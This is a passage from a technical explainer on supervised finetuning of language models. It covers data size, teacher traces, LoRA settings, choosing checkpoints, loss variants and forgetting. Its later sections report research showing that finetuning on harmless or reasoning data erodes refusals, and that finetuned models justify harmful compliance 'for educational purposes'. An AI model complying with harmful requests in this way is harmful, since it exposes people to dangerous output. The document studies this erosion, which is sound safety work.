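The number of examples needed depends on the task and the measure of success. Jha et al. (2023), in *LIMIT*, finetuned two models on sets of 1,000 to 60,000 examples and found that 1,000 to 6,000 were enough for good results on both standard benchmarks and judged responses. Mixing textbook-style questions with open-ended ones worked best on both kinds of evaluation together. A narrow coding task needed more examples. When *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) finetuned models to fill gaps in code, 5,000 examples were far too few on some tests, the gains levelled off between 20,000 and 50,000, and 100,000 were no better.

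A larger mixture can also improve some skills and not others. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) finetuned a base model of 4 billion weights on 3,468 crowdsourced examples and, separately, on Tülu 3, a much larger open mixture. The model trained on Tülu 3 followed precise instructions on 72% of prompts, compared with 58% for the model trained on the small set. It was slightly worse at school maths, and only about a third of the claims in either model's short biographies were true.

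Developers of general assistants mostly want breadth, so they use large sets. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes 3.16 million samples, or 1.83 billion tokens, for a model with only 0.3 billion weights. Its developers sorted the data into 1,511 fine categories, which let them measure variety and set quotas. They also generated 116,600 more examples to fill gaps in what the model could do. Manning advises putting the most effort into the responses, and adds that later stages of post-training can correct some of the noise.

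### What the base model already holds

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow instructions while leaving out most of what finetuning is supposed to teach. They first finetuned Llama-2-7B on LIMA's responses with the prompts left blank, so training never paired a request with its answer. A judge model still preferred the result to an ordinarily finetuned model 43% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model won 2.4% of the time against the ordinarily finetuned model.

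The likely reason is that the base model already connects requests with their answers. Hewitt and colleagues compared the probability of the right response to an instruction with that of a good response to another, randomly chosen instruction. The base model gave the right response the higher probability 80% of the time, slightly more often than the finetuned model (77%). But both responses can be very improbable, because other text, such as a second request, is more likely to come next. Training on responses alone makes answers in general more probable, and the model can then use the connection it already has to produce the right one.

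Next, Hewitt and colleagues finetuned the same base model on one narrow task at a time.

| Finetuning data | Examples | Wins against an ordinarily finetuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% |
| School maths problems | 1,000 | 23.7% |
| Poems, given their titles | 571 | 22.9% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% |
| Recipes, given their names | 1,000 | 14.6% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% |

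The model trained only on poems answered in ordinary prose when asked how the US states got their names. The maths model kept to the style of its training data on prompts that resembled maths problems. On most other prompts, its answers resembled that data only in ending with four hash signs and a number, as every maths example did. Only the chess model applied its task to nearly every prompt, answering questions with chess moves.

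Applying three handwritten rules to a base model worked about as well as finetuning on the best of these datasets. The rules made the end token more probable as the response grew longer, penalised repeated words, and changed the probabilities of 15 particular tokens by a fixed amount throughout. With these rules and no training, the base model won 24.4% of comparisons.

So a base model seems to contain the tendency to answer instructions as well as the knowledge, and many different small changes can bring it out. The answers were much worse, however, with all the narrow datasets than with LIMA's broad one. Some pretraining data deliberately includes instructions with answers, which would make the finding less surprising, so Hewitt and colleagues repeated the experiments on an OLMo model whose developers had not intentionally included any. The results were similar. They warn that a model finetuned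 for a single task may well behave like a general chatbot, so developers should test it as one.

The amount of finetuning a model needs depends on its pretraining. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a model that needs no separate finetuning stage because it was pretrained on synthetic text that includes instructions and answer formats. Two otherwise identical models, one pretrained on Wikipedia and the other on educational documents, could not produce valid multiple-choice answers without finetuning. Even after finetuning, they scored 11 to 17 points lower than the first model, so that model had learned more than a format from its pretraining data.

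### New abilities or old ones

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to replace the argument with a measurement. They look for the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task using a base model, whose weights don't count towards the program's length. The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of added weights, and its length measures how much information the adaptation took. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, was enough for the base model Olmo3-32B to solve 72% of a set of school maths problems, whereas none of the base models tested solved more than 30% without help.

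Critics of the hypothesis had pointed out that scores often keep rising as developers add finetuning data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a short program can achieve most of a model's performance even if the last few points require a much longer one. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, did not reach its best maths score until the program was about 6 gigabytes long, roughly the size of the model itself. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also cite two 2025 papers on small sets of reasoning examples, by Ye and colleagues and by Muennighoff and colleagues, as cases in which little data was enough.

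The measurement turns the dispute into one of degree, but it doesn't quite settle whether the model had the ability before finetuning. A short program means that little information was missing, but a model that learns quickly could also acquire a new skill from little information. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that supervised finetuning can either draw out an existing ability or create a new one. If the sample responses are good enough, it may pass on behaviour that the model would never have produced by itself.

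### Facts the model does not know

Facts make a cleaner test than skills because a model can't use general ability to work out where an obscure village is. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first tested what the base model PaLM 2-S knew. They asked it each question 170 times, varying the worked examples in the prompt, and called the fact unknown if every answer was wrong. They then finetuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

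The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the peak of accuracy on held-out questions, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and these did almost no harm. When they kept training until it had learned everything, it began to miss questions it could previously answer. After long training on unknown facts only, accuracy on the best-known facts was 56%, compared with 96% at the early stopping point. The model also got worse at kinds of question that were not in the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make it answer wrongly about who founded a company.

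Finetuning on facts that the base model got right only some of the time gave the highest overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. Gekhman and colleagues take this as evidence that finetuning teaches more than style, since the choice of examples affects how well the model uses what it knows.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found that much of the damage to accuracy had a different cause from the suspected habit of answering without knowledge. They finetuned models on invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. The models learned both kinds completely, so a habit of guessing should have done equal harm. But training on a million realistic names lowered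 accuracy on real places by up to 39 percentage points, while training on the random codes lowered it by at most 4.

Names that were partly realistic and partly code did an intermediate amount of damage. Kaplan and colleagues' explanation is similar to the linear model of how a training step spreads. They argue that an update that moves "Bergadena" towards Greece also moves Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how much the model's internal representations of the two names overlap. Penalising changes in the model's output probabilities during training reduced forgetting of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new ones.

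Interference explains the loss of old facts well, but it less obviously explains confident answers to questions the model could never answer. The guessing account probably still explains some of those. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), earlier work found that finetuned models respond to unfamiliar questions the way their training examples did. If so, a developer can change how a model responds to such questions by changing the examples. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", the model answered only 59% of the test questions but got 62% of those right, compared with 43% when it answered everything. It gave fewer correct answers in total, however, because it answered only about 36% of all the test questions correctly.

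Becker and colleagues tried a similar idea on ordinary instruction data. They split each sample response into separate claims, tested whether the base model could recall each claim when asked in five different ways, and deleted the ones it could not recall. About 79% of the factual claims remained. The share of true claims in the finetuned model's biographies rose from 36% to 56%. But the model refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4, and the number of true claims fell by half.

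A controlled version kept the prompts and the number of refusals fixed and varied only the share of known claims. When all the claims were known, 52% of the claims in the biographies were true, compared with 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were. Raising the known share from none to half therefore made almost no difference in this experiment, which used a single base model and dataset.

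### Who writes the responses

People can write exactly the response a developer wants, but Zhou and colleagues found the work laborious and hard to scale. Human writers also include facts that the model may not know. Developers can instead have the model write its own sample responses, but Becker and colleagues found that this alone didn't make the finetuned model more truthful, since a base model invents things too. The finetuned model became more truthful when they first checked those responses against Wikipedia and removed the unsupported claims.

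Stronger models are cheap to use as teachers and can write well on almost any subject, but a student model can pick up unintended traits from them. The choice of teacher can matter a great deal even among models of similar ability. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, had two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b, solve the same set of about 500,000 maths problems. They kept only the reasoning traces (the written-out working) that ended in the correct answer, finetuned four base models on each teacher's traces, and tested the finetuned models on five sets of competition-style problems.

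| Base model | Average score with DeepSeek traces | Average score with gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

The students trained on gpt-oss traces solved more problems than those trained on DeepSeek traces, even though their training loss settled at a higher value, around 0.6 per token compared with 0.2 to 0.3. Neither longer training nor a higher token limit at test time closed the gap in problems solved.

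Li and colleagues attribute the low loss to the DeepSeek traces containing more routine tokens, such as simple arithmetic, which a model soon predicts almost perfectly and which lower the average. On words where the reasoning changes direction, such as "Perhaps" or "Thus", the losses were much closer, at about 1.5 for DeepSeek and 1.8 for gpt-oss.

They attribute the difference in scores to how the two teachers reason. Using another model to label each step, they found that 33% of DeepSeek's steps proposed a new idea, compared with 23% of gpt-oss's. A new idea was immediately followed by another 53% of the time in DeepSeek's traces and 34% of the time in gpt-oss's. The students learned these patterns, and much of the reasoning of those trained on DeepSeek traces went into ideas they never followed up. Deleting a random tenth of the steps from every trace did little harm to the DeepSeek data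 and sometimes improved it, but did more harm to the gpt-oss data. This is consistent with many of DeepSeek's steps being unnecessary.

Li and colleagues ranked the DeepSeek traces by the share of steps containing words such as "Perhaps", "Another" or "Alternatively". Training Qwen3-8B on the half with the lowest share raised its average from 57.4% to 59.6%, and training on the other half lowered it to 56.2%. Removing the longest fifth of the traces lowered the average to 54.5%, so the gain did not come from shorter traces. The filter closed less than half of the gap to the gpt-oss student, so branching is probably only part of the difference.

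A developer choosing between teachers would do better to finetune a small trial model on each and test it than to compare training losses. The result also makes it harder to separate style from ability. The solutions from both teachers were correct, but their style made a 21-point difference in how many problems Llama3.1-8B could solve.

### A dataset for one behaviour

Suppose a developer wants a model to admit when it does not know a fact. The first step is to write down the rule and its limits: if the user asks for a fact that the model cannot reliably recall and that is not in the prompt, the model should say in one sentence that it does not know, then add anything relevant that it does know.

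The limits matter because this behaviour easily spreads to prompts that don't call for it. Becker and colleagues' more cautious model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction following, most of them requests for creative writing. The dataset therefore needs near-miss prompts, which resemble the target prompts but call for an ordinary answer. The numbers below are a plausible starting point, but no measurements show that they are optimal.

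| Prompts | Number | Sample response |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the base model never answers correctly | 1,000 | Says it does not know |
| Near miss: similar questions it answers correctly always or sometimes | 1,000 | Gives the answer |
| Near miss: questions about an obscure person or place, with a passage that contains the answer | 500 | Answers from the passage |
| Near miss: requests for a story or poem about something that does not exist | 500 | Writes it |
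| Ordinary requests for advice, code, summaries and so on | 1,000 | Helps as usual |

The developer can sort the first two groups with Gekhman and colleagues' method, by asking the base model each question many times. The sorting holds only for that base model. The second group should include plenty of questions that the model gets right only sometimes, since training on these did the most to improve the model's use of what it knows.

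The known and unknown questions should cover the same subjects in the same wording. If all the unknown questions were about villages and all the known ones about film stars, the model could learn to say it doesn't know whenever it is asked about a village. With matched subjects, it has to learn from whatever differs inside it between facts it can recall and facts it can't.

A stronger model can draft the responses in one consistent style, and the developer should remove any claims that the base model can't recall. Before training, the developer sets aside a tenth of each group for testing, along with one kind of near miss that doesn't appear in the training data, such as questions about characters in well-known novels. The test should measure both how often the model invents an answer to an unknown question and how often it claims ignorance on a near miss, because a model that always said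 "I don't know" would get a perfect score on the first measure.

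## Setting up the run and deciding when to stop

Once the dataset is ready, a developer chooses which weights to train, how far each update moves them, how many examples go into each update, and how many passes to make over the data. Good starting values exist for most of these settings. Deciding when to stop is harder, because the training loss can keep falling after the model has stopped improving at its intended task.

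### All the weights or an adapter

Full finetuning changes every weight in the model. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, keeps each original table of weights W fixed and adds a trained correction:

W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

B is a tall, narrow table with r columns, and A is a short, wide one with r rows, where r is the rank. α is a constant, often 32. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 64, B and A hold 262,144 weights each, for a total of 524,288, or 3.1% of the number in W. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins.

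Training needs memory for a gradient and some running averages for every weight it changes. Full finetuning therefore usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model, while training an adapter takes only slightly more than running it, according to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines. Training an adapter also takes just over two-thirds as much computation per pass as full finetuning.

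To find out when an adapter is good enough, Thinking Machines finetuned Llama and Qwen models on two large public datasets, with ranks from 1 to 512 and the best learning rate for each. High-rank adapters learned as fast as full finetuning. Low-rank adapters did too at first, but then learned more slowly, apparently because they had reached their capacity.

A rough calculation shows when an adapter might run out of capacity. Networks can store about 2 bits per weight, and a typical dataset contains about 1 bit per token. The 750,000 tokens of LIMA would fit easily into a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 3 million weights. The 44.5 billion tokens of *Rufus-Air* would not fit into a rank-256 adapter for the same model, which has 0.7 billion weights. This overstates the capacity needed, since a model doesn't have to memorise its dataset, but it explains why adapters suit small jobs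 better than the main finetuning of a general assistant.

The adapter should cover all the layers. Many early users attached adapters only to the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Thinking Machines found that this worked worse than adapting the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights, even when the number of trained weights was the same. This may be because the layers with the most weights contribute most to the gradient similarity between prompts, so if the adapter leaves them out, training on one prompt changes the model's responses to other prompts differently than full finetuning would.

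*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared full finetuning with training an adapter on nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion weights, using four datasets of 5,000 examples each from paying customers. Full finetuning reached an equal or lower loss on held-out examples in all 72 comparisons, but the adapter typically achieved 98% of full finetuning's improvement.

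*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports a clearer gap on a prompt-safety classification task, where full finetuning scored 84.6% and the adapter scored 82.6%. But these runs used learning rates fixed in advance. Searching for better rates raised the adapter's score on validation data by 3.4 points and full finetuning's by only 0.2, so a poorly chosen learning rate could explain the whole gap.

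Adapters and full finetuning can reach equal scores while changing the model in different ways. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that adapters add strong new directions to the weight matrices, while full finetuning does not. It also reports that most of an adapter's forgetting comes from these directions, although adapters forget less overall than full finetuning.

### Learning rate and batch size

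The learning rate is usually the most important setting. O'Neill and colleagues found that about 0.001 worked well for adapters at every model size they tried, while full finetuning did best near 0.00003, a ratio of about 33. Thinking Machines put the ratio at about 10, or perhaps 15 for very short runs, and had no adequate explanation for it. Its *LoRA Primer* warns that a common mistake is to switch from full finetuning to an adapter and keep the old rate.

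A rate of 0.001 is only a starting point. The best adapter rate in the prompt-safety classification study, which used a different kind of network, was twenty times lower. The best rate can also change with the rank, though Thinking Machines saw it change by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. Some of the reported gains from newer LoRA variants may come from better-tuned rates. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared ten methods, including plain LoRA, and found that all reached similar peak scores once each had a suitable rate.

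If the learning rate is too high, training becomes unstable. In the experiments of O'Neill and colleagues, every unstable run used 0.003, three times the recommended value, and the larger models failed first. Most developers lower the rate gradually, often along a cosine curve. At 0.001, this gave a slightly lower loss than a constant rate. At 0.003, runs with a constant rate ended with a loss per token 1.7 to 5.0 above their own lowest, enough to ruin the model.

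Batch size is the number of examples that contribute to one update. With 5,000 examples, a batch of 8 gives 625 updates per pass and a batch of 64 gives 78. Small batches reached a lower loss on the same data in about the same time. Large batches can also hurt adapter training more than they hurt full finetuning, and raising the adapter's rank doesn't help. For a small dataset, a batch of 8 to 32 is a sensible starting point.

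The rank matters less. O'Neill and colleagues found gains up to about 64 and a loss at most 0.003 higher at 32.

### Why a falling loss is a poor guide

A falling training loss means the model is getting better at predicting the sample responses. From the second pass on, the model has already seen every response, so part of the improvement may come from memorizing their exact wording. Developers therefore also compute a validation loss, the same loss on examples kept out of training.

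Validation loss can also rise while the answers improve. Suppose half of the held-out answers begin with "A" and half with "The", and both are equally good. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 on the first word. If training raises the probability of "The" to 0.99 and lowers that of "A" to 0.01, the average loss on the first word rises to 2.31, though the answers are no worse.

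*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports on 11 runs that trained agents, models that work through a task in many steps. In 10 of the runs, validation loss was lowest after the first pass, but the agent completed the most tasks after the third pass or later. Stopping at the lowest loss would have reduced the share of tasks completed by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points.

*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) compares ways of choosing among checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Across 75 runs, mostly on maths, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was on average 0.76 points less accurate than the last one. Choosing the checkpoint that answered the most validation questions correctly worked better than choosing by loss, but not measurably better than keeping the last checkpoint.

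Validation loss can still help in choosing a learning rate. O'Neill and colleagues found that it ranked runs reasonably well when the model, dataset and method were the same, but it did not rank models from different families. Scoring each checkpoint's answers to new prompts is a safer way to decide when to stop. If the differences between checkpoints are too small to measure, the last checkpoint of a run of sensible length is a good default.

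Choosing how long to train is the difficult part. On their customer datasets, O'Neill and colleagues found that after about two passes over the data, the validation loss rose, the judged quality of the answers stopped improving, and the model got worse at following other instructions. Adding examples lowered the loss but did not make more passes worthwhile.

### When the trained domain keeps improving

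A score on new prompts can also mislead if all the prompts come from the training distribution. For *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 models that combine a small language model with a network that processes DNA, RNA or protein data. They tested each model on the kinds of cases it was trained on and on other kinds.

In the DNA task, the model works out how a genetic variant leads to a disease through a chain of molecular interactions. It was also tested on networks of interactions that were not in the training data. For the model with 1.7 billion weights, accuracy on familiar networks rose from about 68% after one pass to 90% after 16. Accuracy on new networks peaked at about 73% after two to four passes, then fell to 68% by the 32nd. A developer who tracked only accuracy on familiar networks would have trained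 well past the point where the model did best on new ones.

The same happened with a larger model and in the RNA task, where the model picks a drug target and the outside test used a disease missing from the training data. In the RNA task, outside accuracy fell about 18 points from its peak.

Adding more data was safer than making more passes over the same data. In a single pass over protein data, increasing the number of examples from 4,000 to 20,000 raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.17 to 0.23 on familiar species and from 0.11 to 0.22 on new ones. Most of the gain came from the first half of the data.

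Starting reinforcement learning from a good supervised checkpoint improved both kinds of score. When eight passes were split between the two methods, using one to three for supervised finetuning and then the rest for reinforcement learning generally gave the best outside accuracy. But a pass of reinforcement learning takes more compute, so counting passes equally somewhat favours it.

### Does supervised finetuning only memorise?

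Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, popularized the contrast between supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning. They used two tasks whose rules they could change between training and testing. In GeneralPoints, the model must combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, the model follows directions through city streets. It trained on commands such as "north" and "southeast", and the test used "left" and "slightly right". The prompt always stated the current rule.

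Chu and colleagues began with supervised finetuning of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, then continued training with one of the two methods, using equal computation for each. They ran each task once with text descriptions and once with images. The table gives the share of games solved in GeneralPoints and the share of correct steps in V-IRL, both under the changed rules.

| Task | Starting point | More supervised finetuning | Reinforcement learning |
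|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% probably means that the model kept answering "north" whatever the prompt asked for. The rule never changed in the training data, so the model didn't need to use it. But reinforcement learning on the same single rule did not have this effect, so the narrow data can't be the whole explanation.

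Some of the difference came from practice at correcting mistakes. During reinforcement learning, the model could try again after a checker commented on its answer. With ten rounds of checking, accuracy under the changed GeneralPoints rule rose by 6.0 points, but with one round it rose by only 0.5.

Chu and colleagues still found supervised finetuning useful as preparation for reinforcement learning. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, every run failed, because the model's responses rambled and the program could not find an answer to score. Reinforcement learning also couldn't restore the performance of a model that had had far too much supervised finetuning.

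Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, replied that transfer depends on how long the training lasts, what the examples contain and how capable the base model is. (This is not the Ren who studied learning dynamics.) They finetuned Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 maths problems with long reasoning traces from a larger model, keeping only traces that reached the right answer. After one pass through the data, they saw the familiar pattern in which maths scores had improved a lot while some other scores had barely moved or had fallen.

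Ren and colleagues then trained for eight passes. Scores on code, science and instruction following dipped early, recovered, and ended above the base model's. Responses became very long during the dip and shortened as the scores recovered. They take this to mean that the model first copied the length of the reasoning and only later learned to use the reasoning.

They also varied the training data, with the following results after eight passes.

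| Training data | Competition maths | Code | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Maths with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same answers without the reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| The same problems with human-written solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| A number game with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

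The human-written solutions were short and often skipped steps, and training on them made the model worse at everything in the table. The number game, Countdown, is much like GeneralPoints, yet training on it improved science answers. Its traces show the model trying an approach, checking it and going back, which is also useful for other kinds of problem. However, a model must already have some ability to benefit from training on traces. The Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights gained little or got worse when trained on the maths traces.

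Repeating examples also helped. With 640 updates of 32 examples each, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science test, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000. Fesser and colleagues found the opposite for biology, but their models were small, and their outside tests involved different biological mechanisms, which a model doesn't learn by getting better at checking its work. Long reasoning traces are also harder to learn than short answers, so the two-pass limit for customer tasks may not apply to them.

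Training on the maths traces improved the models' reasoning, but it also made them comply with many more harmful requests, often after justifying their compliance with phrases such as "for educational purposes". Such justifications appeared in 67% of the finetuned model's responses to harmful requests, compared with 31% after training without the reasoning and 6% for the base model.

The slogan is too broad, but the reply doesn't overturn the original result. Supervised finetuning did worst when the test rule contradicted the training rule, and Ren and colleagues did not test that case. They ran reinforcement learning on the same maths problems for the same number of updates, and supervised finetuning scored higher on all five reasoning tests. But the supervised run learned from a larger model's traces, and the two runs did not use equal computation.

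### Losses that aim below certainty

Some researchers blame the standard loss for poor transfer, because it pushes the probability of every sample token toward 1, even when other tokens would do as well. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite it as reinforcement learning in which only an exact copy of the sample response earns a reward. The model produces that copy with probability *p*, so the reward must be weighted by 1/*p* to match supervised finetuning. They argue that the huge weights on improbable responses make the model overfit. Their method, dynamic finetuning (DFT), cancels these weights by multiplying the loss on each token by the model's current probability for that token.

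*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compare such losses. The standard loss's gradient is the model's probabilities minus the target, so subtracting any other loss's gradient from the probabilities gives that loss's target. DFT's target is a mixture of the standard target, with weight *p*, and the model's current probabilities, with weight 1 − *p*.

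In the bacterium example, the sample token "A" has a probability of 0.15. DFT's target for it is 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.28.

The paper's own method, TARGET-SFT, replaces the second part of the mixture with a blend of the model's probabilities and a teacher model's. If the teacher gives "The", "In", "A" and "Well" probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.55 and 0.05, and the blend weights both models equally, the target for "A" is 0.42.

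Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should SFT Learn?*, point out that a token can be improbable because it is a bad fit or because it is what the example should teach. Their method, CIG-SFT, uses a frozen copy of the original model to compute the token's probability with and without the prompt. The more the prompt raises that probability, the further the training target is set above the token's current probability. Suppose the token "A" has a probability of 0.05 without the prompt and 0.15 with it. At their usual setting, the target is 0.37. If the prompt made no difference, the target would equal the current probability and the token would have no effect on training.

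| First token | Current probability | Standard target | DFT | TARGET-SFT | CIG-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" (sample response) | 0.15 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| "The" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| "In" | 0.30 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| "Well" | 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The targets move as the model changes, so many repetitions could still bring "A" close to certainty. The losses differ mainly in how hard they push on improbable tokens. For a token with a probability of 0.001, DFT pushes a thousandth as hard as the standard loss.

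The reported gains over the standard loss are large in maths and much smaller in code. Wu and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100,000 problems, and its average over five tests rose from 21.3% to 23.6% with the standard loss and to 37.2% with DFT. In a separate comparison on the same base model, Gu and colleagues measured 19.7% for the standard loss, 31.7% for DFT and 38.5% for CIG-SFT. In code, the scores were 32.8% for the standard loss and 35.4% for CIG-SFT.

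These tests probably overstate the benefit of the new losses, because most of their maths data came from NuminaMath, whose human-written solutions did so much harm in the experiments of Ren and colleagues. A loss that mostly ignores surprising tokens has an obvious advantage when many of those tokens are bad, but with better data it can do worse than the standard loss. When Xie and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on high-quality medical reasoning, the standard loss scored 47.4% and weighting by probability only 38.6%. TARGET-SFT, which needs a teacher, scored 47.7%, hardly more than the standard loss, though it had the best average in all ten of their settings.

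DFT also seems to make models more reliable at what they could already do. Gu and colleagues gave each model 16 attempts at every problem. The DFT model was right far more often on average than the base model, but it solved only 51.1% of the problems at least once, compared with 55.6% for the base model. The CIG-SFT model solved 63.5% at least once.

All three papers tested models with at most 8 billion weights, mainly on questions with checkable answers. DFT looks like a poor choice for teaching a new behaviour, such as admitting ignorance, because the first words of the new response may be among the improbable tokens it ignores. The standard loss on good data is still the sensible default.

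### What to log

A useful log records the learning rate, training loss and validation loss throughout the run. At each checkpoint, it also records the average response length, scores on the trained task and on other tasks, and the share of harmful requests the model refuses. Saving a few complete responses makes the numbers easier to interpret.

| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | What to try |
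|---|---|---|
| Loss jumps up and stays well above its minimum | Learning rate too high | Restart with a third of the rate, and lower it during the run |
| An adapter's loss barely falls from the start | Rate carried over from full finetuning | Raise the rate about tenfold |
| An adapter learns normally, then falls behind one of higher rank | Too little capacity for the data | Raise the rank or train all the weights |
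| Validation loss rises while scores on new answers improve | Often no fault: the model has become surer of its wording | Continue, and choose the checkpoint by its answers |
| Trained-task score rises while outside scores fall | Too many passes over narrow data | Use an earlier checkpoint, or add data and make fewer passes |
| Outside scores fall early while responses grow long | Possibly the dip in learning long reasoning | Continue, and see whether responses shorten and scores recover |
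| All scores fall late in the run and responses grow long again | Overtraining | Use an earlier checkpoint, with a lower rate or fewer passes next time |
| Correct answers run on to the length limit | End token missing from the loss | Correct the mask and retrain |
| Reasoning improves while refusals of harmful requests fall | Side effect of the reasoning traces | Treat it as a failed run, whatever the other scores |

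The early dip and the start of overfitting can look the same at a single checkpoint. Ren and colleagues could tell them apart only because they kept training and saving checkpoints. When a run on long reasoning traces seems to be getting worse after one pass through the data, a few more passes will usually show which is happening, and the earlier checkpoint can still be used if they don't help.

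## Skills and refusals lost in finetuning

Finetuning can damage behaviour that the examples don't cover. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the sample responses, so training can lower it while making the answers to other prompts worse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, or just forgetting. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, taught models that handle images to solve nine-piece jigsaw puzzles by listing the pieces' numbers in order. When later asked to locate an object in a picture, a finetuned model often gave a list of numbers instead of the labelled coordinates it had given before.

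A model can lose its refusals in the same way. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines harmless finetuning data as data that contains neither harmful content nor refusals. Such data has no examples to correct the model if it begins to refuse less often.

### Harmless data and harmful requests

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, finetuned two chat models for one pass over ordinary instruction data. The datasets were Alpaca and Dolly, which are general collections of instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images. Each model received 330 harmful requests before and after finetuning, and GPT-4 scored its responses for harm from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of responses that scored 5.

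| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Openly harmful examples did far more damage than any of these datasets.

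Later tests show the same effect, though its size varies a lot. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) repeated the Dolly experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and on Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion weights, and all three became substantially more harmful. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), even finetuning on school maths problems substantially weakened the refusals of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. But Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, call the loss from ordinary harmless data "comparatively modest" in their tests on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. These are all open models from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't show how large the effect would be in the largest models of 2026.

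Wang and colleagues found that harmless examples can do much more damage when they train the model to answer prompts it would initially have refused. The model may then learn to refuse less in general. Developers who want to reduce false refusals face this risk, since they also have to train the model to answer where it used to refuse. It seems wise to include refusals of truly harmful requests in the same dataset.

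The model still seems able to recognise harm after finetuning on harmless data. *DataShield* (2026) examined models' internal activations and found that harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable after such finetuning, although the models had become more likely to comply. Complying with harmful requests is different from emergent misalignment, in which a model gives hostile answers to innocent questions.

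### Why refusals wear away easily

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of their harmful requests. The base model, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but this fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model could already continue a refusal, so refusal training could succeed by making the opening words more probable and changing little else.

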